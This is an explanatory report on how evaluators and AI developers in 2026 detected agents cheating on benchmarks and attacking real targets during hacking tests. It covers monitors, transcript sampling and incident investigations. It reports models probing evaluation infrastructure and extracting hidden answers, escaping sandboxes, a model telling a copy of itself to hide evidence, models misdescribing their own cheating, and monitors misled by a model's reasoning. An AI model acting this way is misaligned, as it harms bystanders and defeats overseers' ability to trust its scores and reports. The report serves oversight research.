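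Clearer rules reduce cheating but don't stop it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions than they had before. Some cheating also moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

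Closing the loophole is more reliable. CAISI decided to run its coding tests without internet access, and to let models in hacking tests install software but reach only approved websites. However, real hackers can use the internet, so a test that restricts access may understate how much a model could help them.

CAISI also asks evaluators to publish transcripts, or at least the settings they used and how they checked for cheating. It does so because its staff realised, while investigating, that they had given models internet access on SWE-bench Verified when other evaluators had not. The benchmark's documentation did not give a clear preferred setting, so staff learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted. Two published scores for the same model on the same test could therefore have measured different things, and readers could not have known this from the scores alone.

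### Cheating in the British institute's tests

UK AISI's July 2026 study covered five models and counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It defined cheating more narrowly than CAISI did, as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules forbid. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's charts, and 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告*, gives the number of runs for the three OpenAI models.

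| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 of 475 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | not given |

The counts of 60 and 54 fit the published percentages if those models also had 475 runs each. If so, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only seven runs, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the models attempted the same tasks.

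These rates are minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts, and UK AISI does not give its estimate of how many. Comparisons between models depend on the share it missed for each. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.4's attempts but only 60 per cent of Opus 4.7's, the true rates would be about 15.7 and 15.2 per cent. The monitor could plausibly catch a larger share of some models' attempts than others', because it read their reasoning as well as their actions, and the amount of visible reasoning varied.

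The models' common workarounds were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In the most extreme case, staff had made a task impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and tried to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, and the institute learned of it from a security alert. The score would have shown only that the model failed the task.

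UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more than its ability alone. In an earlier experiment, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. According to CAISI's *Background*, more capable models generally cheated more often on these tests, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Both results may be right, since a model has a stronger incentive to cheat on an impossible task than on a hard but fair one.

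Rates also vary widely between tests. CheatBench, a benchmark from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. These figures depend on how tempting the shortcuts are, what the instructions say and what the evaluators count, so none of them is a fixed property of a model.

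UK AISI says that staff manually review transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating in those results has gone undetected. The review is manageable because cheating can inflate a score only in runs that the model passed, so staff can skip the failures. If a model passed 190 of 475 runs, reading the passes for ten minutes each would take about 32 hours.

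The claim doesn't rule out missed cheating, because if a model cheated so well that staff took the run for an honest success, the institute would make the same statement in good faith. The institute also expects its combination of manual review and monitoring to become less effective as models improve, and it warns that outside evaluators under pressure to work quickly may not have time for careful checks. The institute doesn't say how many transcripts staff read or how long they spend on each.

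### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Asking a model whether it did anything it shouldn't have takes less work than reading its transcripts, but it is an unreliable way to detect cheating. When UK AISI tried it, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often called it allowed. Some of these answers may come from misunderstanding the rules, but an evaluator who relied on them would still get the wrong result.

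Models' visible reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of the actions that counted as cheating, because the model sets how much it writes at each step. In 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign that the action was unauthorised. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

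Even when a transcript includes a model's reasoning, that reasoning can also mislead a reader. The institute saw models consider whether an action would count as cheating and then do it anyway. In October 2026 it published a follow-up on agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 that had attacked real people and systems during a test. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model agreed when asked that the attack would be harmful, but still carried it out when allowed to continue. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never simulated targets for real ones.

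A transcript shows one course of events, and a reader can only guess whether the model's stated reason caused its action. Researchers can test the reason by restarting the run many times from the same point with one fact changed. In the follow-up, the model attacked just as often when researchers added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, so its belief that the target was simulated probably didn't cause the attacks.

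Experiments like this need many runs and a lot of staff time, so evaluators can do them for only a few important cases. For the rest, they have to judge mainly from what the model did. That may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Three results for one model

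After testers find cheating, they still have to decide what to do with the score, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

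METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some cases, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
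| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails honestly three times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if those attempts are left out. A time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so the same ten transcripts could put this task above, below or exactly at the model's time horizon.

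Each method also depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is probably too harsh in some cases. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a skill it may lack. Leaving the runs out works only if models cheat equally often on tasks they could solve and tasks they couldn't. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

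METR (2026) did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The difference between them is large enough to change how the model ranks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks and far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. A reader who saw only the usual figure of 11.3 hours would have seen the most cautious estimate of the model's ability without knowing how much it depended on the scoring.

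METR therefore relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable but less independent than METR's own measurement would have been. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

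CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard the affected runs when cheating is rare, and have a judge mark them as failures during scoring when it is common. This advice would not have settled GPT-5.6 Sol's result, which is 71 hours if the runs are discarded and 11.3 hours if they are marked as failures. Evaluators following the same advice could publish very different numbers, so they need to state which method they used and preferably give the result for each.

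METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI's own monitoring had caught similar behaviour inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about it, which suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported that the model had tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. If a future model's transcripts look clean, evaluators will need other evidence, such as training records, to decide whether its behaviour has really improved.

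### Anthropic's check of contractors' conversations

Developers also use transcript review to find out what people did with a model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges without the filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from sending these conversations for review.

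Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but one person reading the 133 million exchanges at a minute each would need more than a thousand years of full-time work. The company instead had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Anthropic sorted them by source.

| Source of the flagged transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
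| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none reported |
| Planned red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | all 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

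Staff concentrated their reading in the right place if the main worry was contractors who had no reason to ask about biological weapons. But Anthropic also reports that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have been in the second row of the table, where staff read 30 of 378 transcripts. If one of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8 per cent chance of including it. If 34 had been, the sample would still have missed them all about one time in 20. Staff could have read the other 348 in about 58 hours, at ten minutes each.

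Nobody reported reading a sample of conversations that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, so the check gives no direct evidence of how many the monitor missed. The check also covered only what people asked, not what the model answered. Someone careful could split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones, each of which might pass. Most conversations were short, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

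Outsiders have to trust the numbers, since only Anthropic has the transcripts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) credits the company with revealing things it did not have to, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other similar problems it didn't know about.

### How much random reading can find

Random reading is the simplest check on all of this, because it doesn't depend on a monitor. If a share p of runs is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one bad run, a team needs

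n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly 3 divided by p. The table applies the formula to rates from the studies above and to a much rarer behaviour.

| Share of runs that are bad | Example | Transcripts to read | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat in UK AISI's tests | 20 | about 3 hours |
| 4.8% | Successful cheating on CAISI's CVE-Bench | 61 | about 10 hours |
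| 0.3% | Successful cheating in CAISI's Cybench records | about 1,000 | about 166 hours |
| 0.01% | One run in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 5,000 hours |

An afternoon of reading would probably show an evaluator that GPT-5.4 sometimes cheats, but finding a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000 would take one person nearly three years of work. CAISI also warns, from experience, that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour. If even one in a million of Anthropic's contractor conversations were harmful, there would be about 133 harmful ones, and someone picking conversations at random would have to read about three million to find one.

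The formula also works only if readers recognise every bad run they read. If they notice only half of GPT-5.4's cheating, they need 42 transcripts instead of 20. If a model hides its cheating so well that readers never notice, no number of transcripts is enough. Long transcripts make both problems worse, because ten minutes is too short to follow hours of work.

Finding one case of a behaviour is also much easier than measuring how common the behaviour is. If a team reads 50 transcripts and seven show cheating, its best estimate of the cheating rate is 14 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 27 per cent. That estimate would be enough to decide that the scores need correcting, but not to tell whether a new model cheats less than the last one.

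A team that knows where bad runs are likely to be can find them faster than by reading transcripts at random. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks, so reading one successful run from each of the 15 tasks would probably have exposed the main ones faster than reading 61 transcripts picked at random. Cheating that raises a score will also be found among the passing runs. But a team that reads only the transcripts it suspects will miss problems it hasn't thought of, and random reading is one of the few checks that can find those.

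Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is least useful when the monitor is good, because few of those runs are bad. Still, a team that read 300 unflagged transcripts in 50 hours and found nothing could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 unflagged runs was bad. That would be good evidence about cheating as common as UK AISI measured, but almost no evidence about sabotage that occurs in one run out of 10,000.

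## Who noticed when automated tests went wrong in 2026

In 2026, AI agents in several hacking tests attacked real companies and people when they should have attacked only simulated targets. At Anthropic, this happened in so few runs that reading runs at random would almost certainly have missed it. Software ran the tests, and the testers found out days or months later.

| Test | When the agents attacked | How the testers found out | Delay |
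|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR in August | About seven months |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Search of old transcripts on 23 and 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | About a week |
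| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | Security alert on 28 July | Up to three days |

Only UK AISI found its incident without outside prompting. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old tests, and Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing for an outside review.

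### The attack on Hugging Face

During an OpenAI hacking test, agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment that should have been sealed. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. An attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public three days later. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

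Investigators could then draw on two sets of records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the attack, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy security tests. OpenAI had its own records of the agents, including their messages to each other. Even when the developer has more records, the victim's are useful as independent evidence for checking the developer's account.

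METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours. The three investigators had about 144 working hours between them during their six days at OpenAI, so they had little choice but to give much of the reading to AI agents.

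That probably matters less for counting messages than for judging motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring software worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. Reaching that kind of conclusion requires interpreting many messages in context, and the investigators trusted the agents' judgement less than their own.

### Anthropic's search of old tests

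On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began looking for similar cases. By the next day it had found three incidents, each involving a different model. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the tests were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access and neither company knew.

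Nobody was watching these runs live, although each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. In one incident a model published malware on a public site, and 15 outside machines installed it. The site's security systems removed the malware within about an hour, but nobody traced it back to Anthropic's test as a result.

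In another incident, the model broke into an organisation's systems, but eventually the model itself identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic at first saw this as a sign that newer models might behave better. When researchers later restarted the run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them were affected. The previous section's sampling formula assumes an unlimited supply of transcripts, but here the reader would get through a large part of the whole pile. Someone who reads a share f of the runs has a chance of about (1 − f)⁶ of missing all six. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one,

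f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

so the reader would need about 39 per cent of the runs, or some 55,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is more than five years of full-time work, and ten minutes would not be enough to follow a run that lasted a day.

Even then, the reader might have found only one of the three incidents, because four of the six runs came from the same incident and the other two incidents each happened in a single run. For a 95 per cent chance of finding all three, someone would have to read about 97.5 per cent of the transcripts.

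Anthropic did not say how large a sample of test transcripts its software usually reviewed, but a random 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs. The software would also have needed instructions to look for internet access, and nobody had a reason to give it those instructions while everyone believed the tests were sealed.

The July search was faster because an AI agent did it and because OpenAI's disclosure had shown what to look for. Checking whether a model had reached the internet from a test that should have had no connection is much easier than checking whether it behaved badly in general.

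### The incident that the search missed

In September Anthropic disclosed that the agent's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and among them was a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. That brought the total to seven runs and meant the problem had started at least three months earlier than Anthropic had thought.

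A better monitor would not have helped, because nobody had given it those transcripts. Reviewers usually worry about how often a monitor misjudges the transcripts it receives, but they also need to check that it received all of them, which is harder when software selects them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. Reading those by hand at ten minutes each would have taken one person nearly 900 years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

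The result is reassuring, but less than the number 481 million might lead readers to think. The first pass could find only misbehaviour that left signs of internet access, so it could not have detected sabotage that stayed inside a sealed environment. The search also found all four known cases, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 40 per cent of incidents would still find all four about once in 40 tries, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

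OpenAI also disclosed a case separate from Hugging Face, in which a model attacked a real site during a hacking test at Irregular after the test environment reached the internet by mistake. Irregular later said that all its customers' disclosures traced back to one issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, unless those scenarios shared a faulty setup. Each developer could see only its own runs, so only Irregular could see that several customers had the same problem.

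SC Media's commentator wants buyers of such tests to ask for the right to have past runs traced. If an evaluator discovers months later that it set up an environment incorrectly, it should be able to tell each customer which of their runs used that environment. To do this, the evaluator would have to record the version and settings used for every run. No one would have learned from these records that the internet was open, but once one customer had found the fault, the others could have learned quickly whether it affected them.

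### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, and gave it much more time than OpenAI did. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR could ask for transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

Access to transcripts from other periods is important because an investigator who receives only the transcripts of known incidents can explain those cases but can't find new ones. Anthropic's experience supports this, since preparing for METR's investigation exposed a gap in its first search. Employees may know which tests people were worried about, or which records nobody had checked. UK AISI also planned an independent review of its own incident by METR, so one non-profit was to examine the failures of two leading developers and a government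 institute within a few months.

### UK AISI's security alert

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated company network with an existing one. It left internet access open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

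The institute had not built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The alert depended partly on how the agent chose to connect. The test allowed internet traffic, so the same behaviour over an ordinary connection might not have looked unusual. A security alert had also exposed the most extreme case in the institute's cheating study, so general security monitoring twice found something the tests were not built to report.

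The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July and continued for three days. Automated runs continue over the weekend, when fewer people are likely to be watching them. In the meantime, a volunteer who maintained an open-source project rejected harmful code that an agent had submitted, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

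In the hours and days after the alert, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and experts who read transcripts by hand. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, so a random sample of ten of its transcripts would have had about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one bad run. People reading transcripts would have found the problem in UK AISI's test within a few days, whereas Anthropic needed software to find six runs among 141,006.

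A person also made the decision that allowed the incident. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Reading more transcripts from earlier tests might not have prompted it to do so sooner, because those models may have given no cause for concern.

### How early someone could have stepped in

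People acted quickly once they knew about a problem. UK AISI stopped its tests within an hour, and Anthropic stopped its own on the first day of its search. Most of the delay came before anyone knew, and it is unclear how much a live monitor would have shortened it.

During a run at Anthropic, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and reached the real internet at about action 30. It tried several improper things after that, but outside machines did not install its software until about action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, someone would have had about seven hours to notice between the first warning sign and the installation, even if the run lasted only 10 hours.

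Stopping the run would have been the simplest response, but a blunt message might also have worked. Researchers at Anthropic restarted the run near points where the model took harmful actions and added a reminder of which systems it was allowed to access. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of repeats when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. In another experiment, they inserted a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet. The model then never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of repeats it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

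Asking the model would have been much less reliable. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time its software went public, it almost never did, so someone who checked late would have received a confident but wrong answer.

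Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, and those that check autonomous actions in its coding products would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run caught the other incidents but missed Mythos 5's, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

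These results favour the live monitors, though Anthropic developed them after the incidents, knowing what they had to catch. The other monitor's failure is more informative. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of cases. A monitor that sees only the computer's output, without the model's explanation, might therefore be harder to mislead. It might also raise more false alarms, because test builders try to make simulated networks look real.

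Live monitoring would need little human time if it covered only the riskiest tests. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one run in 1,000, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each stop. Then 141,006 runs would produce 141 false alarms and 47 hours of checking. At the same rate, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's larger search would produce 481,000 false alarms and more than 90 years of work for one person. Developers therefore have to choose which tests' alarms a person will check, and Anthropic had not given third-party tests enough priority.

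### Why earlier audits gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release audits and tests had not prepared the company for these incidents. Anthropic wrote that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had seen milder misalignment. Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords and keys in a way Anthropic considered reckless.

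Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no intended solution within the rules. An audit with ten times as many conversations would probably have produced more examples of the milder behaviour but might still have missed this.

Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate therefore suggests an improvement, but it doesn't show what the models would do in a real environment.

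Understanding the incidents took much longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly and should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said.

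The longer analysis used thousands of small judgements, such as whether a passage showed that the model recognised a real system. Language models made most of them, and Anthropic acknowledged that staff could not check every one. Anthropic trusted comparisons between two conditions more than any single percentage, because a judge that is always a little too strict affects both sides of a comparison. For the same reason, the drop from 90 to 40 per cent described above is stronger evidence than either number alone.

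### Why the discovery took so long

Some of the evidence favors the review tools. Within a day, Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 runs that no one had noticed for months. It later checked a collection more than 3,000 times larger. UK AISI combined scanning and reading to account for every run. In all these cases, the records already existed, and software could search them faster than any team of people could.

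But a three-month delay is harder to excuse when a tool can find an incident in a day. Anthropic had been running hacking tests since February 2025, and it admitted that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic began a company-wide drive to improve its security in early April 2026, at about the time of the earliest incidents in its first report. It wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

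Anthropic had noticed problems much faster where it was already looking. In February it saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, for example by writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist. It discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier version. Dedicated staff and tools monitored training runs for such behaviour, but an outside company's hacking tests were not monitored as closely.

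The second explanation is more convincing, because nobody had run the tools on the right records in the months before the search. The tools themselves had not failed. The favourable account also leaves out the January incident, which the July search missed. Still, hindsight makes the search look easier than it was. Before 21 July, a reviewer would have had to suspect that a test everyone described as sealed was open, and then decide that it was worth checking more than a hundred thousand runs.

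Checking the setup would have taken far less work than reading transcripts. Trying to reach the internet from each test environment before the first run takes minutes, no matter how many runs follow. Anthropic listed this check among the measures that might have prevented its incidents. It would not have prevented those at OpenAI and UK AISI. OpenAI's agents used a flaw that an ordinary connection test would not have found, so OpenAI needed a monitor that could detect an escape. UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and it needed someone to reconsider an old decision about risk.

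### Pauses and new monitoring

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. During the pause, it ran automated monitors over recent internal tests. They found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's containment software to reach outside resources. They did find several mistakes in how staff had set up the containment, which models had used without compromising outside systems. The second finding is closer to what happened at Irregular, since a model can use a setup mistake without having to break the containment software.

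The company then added the live detector, the requirements for outside testers and the manual review of risky training environments. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The reassignment of about 150 engineers was part of the drive that began in April, not a response to the incidents. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

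The new detector created a problem in training, because a model that gets a lower reward whenever the detector stops it may learn to avoid the detector instead of the behaviour. Anthropic modified the training version to reduce this incentive, but did not describe how. Evaluations don't have this problem, because the model isn't learning from the result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, after several of its teams had worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity body. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test and check that each task has a solution they intended. The institute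 described these changes as the first phase of the work.

Later that month, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the institute had resumed testing frontier models. This referred to the end of the separate dispute over access to American models.

AISI (2026) also concluded that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly. But if a network blocks every route to the outside, a run without an incident shows that the block worked and gives little evidence of what the model would have done without it. Testers still need separate experiments on the model's behaviour, such as the simulated ones Anthropic built.

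OpenAI has also tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The recordings test whether a monitor would have caught past incidents, and the simulations can add other cases that their designers think of.

The US government published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the document, which CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Several of the practices concern who pays attention and when:

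- Testers should use both people and AI systems to attack their monitors before relying on them.
- They should plan what to shut down if a monitor fails or if someone tampers with it, as well as when it raises an alarm.
- Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown all work, and senior leaders should accept the remaining risk.
- They should report near misses to the government, and tell the public about incidents as early as is feasible where appropriate.

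The second practice covers tests that continue after their monitor has crashed, which did not happen in any of the 2026 incidents. Such a test is no safer than one that never had a monitor, though staff may believe it is. The practice on near misses could matter most for an outside company that tests models for several developers, since the other customers could learn from a small fault that one of them reports. But the document is voluntary, and as of October the British government had only announced its plan to include the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses in its cybersecurity bill.

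By 1 December, UK AISI had published its results from the Zero Energy network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours. That is longer than a working week, so a person can be on call but can't follow the whole run, and software has to monitor it.

A fault in the network's router also let the models reach protected internal systems directly, when the designers had intended them to break into the outer machines first. An American security company had helped build the network, and the NCSC had helped review its security design. The fault put nobody outside the network at risk, but it made the test easier than it should have been. A check for open internet access would not have revealed it, because the opening was between two parts of the simulated network.

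## How outside reviewers judge the evidence

Most accounts of the 2026 incidents came from the organisations whose tests went wrong. Outside reviewers have also judged the testing, but they saw different evidence. Some had only published documents, others could send the companies written questions, and a few read transcripts inside a company.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six subjects. Staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Five companies answered. Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the subjects they knew from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades.

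Testing comes under "risk assessment", which has six indicators. Three concern the company's own work: its tests for dangerous abilities, how clearly it explains its elicitation, and whether it runs human uplift studies. The other three are independent review of the company's tests, testing by outsiders before release, and bug bounties.

| Company | Model | Grade for risk assessment | What the panel noted |
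|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Strong tests of AI research ability and scheming, no independent audit |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | Broadest range of risks, outside testing finished after wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Less detailed reporting, no formal audit |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | More tests than before, none for manipulation |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D- | No results on AI research, weak elicitation |
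| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Various | F | Little to assess |

The panel found that no company had run a human uplift study on its model in the table. Anthropic had done so for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not reported a randomised uplift study since GPT-5. Google's nearest evidence was a laboratory trial of novices that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers run automated tests on every model but human studies on only a few, so they have to assume the older human results still apply. That assumption is weakest when the new model scores much higher on the automated tests than the older one.

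The panel also found that almost no company had anyone independent checking its evaluations. It thought companies paid too little attention to the period when staff use a model before the public can. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to this period, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

These findings are more informative than the overall grades, because testing counts for only one sixth of a company's overall score, alongside subjects such as whistleblowing and military contracts. If OpenAI's testing grade rose from C+ to A, its overall score would rise only from 2.28 to about 2.56. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Those two indicators reflect the institute's aims, but neither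 affects the testing grades.

The panel members chose how much each indicator counted, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the members agreed. Some judgements look uneven. The summary mentions that Meta left out manipulation tests. The evidence sheets list none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 either, yet two reviewers praised OpenAI for the breadth of its testing.

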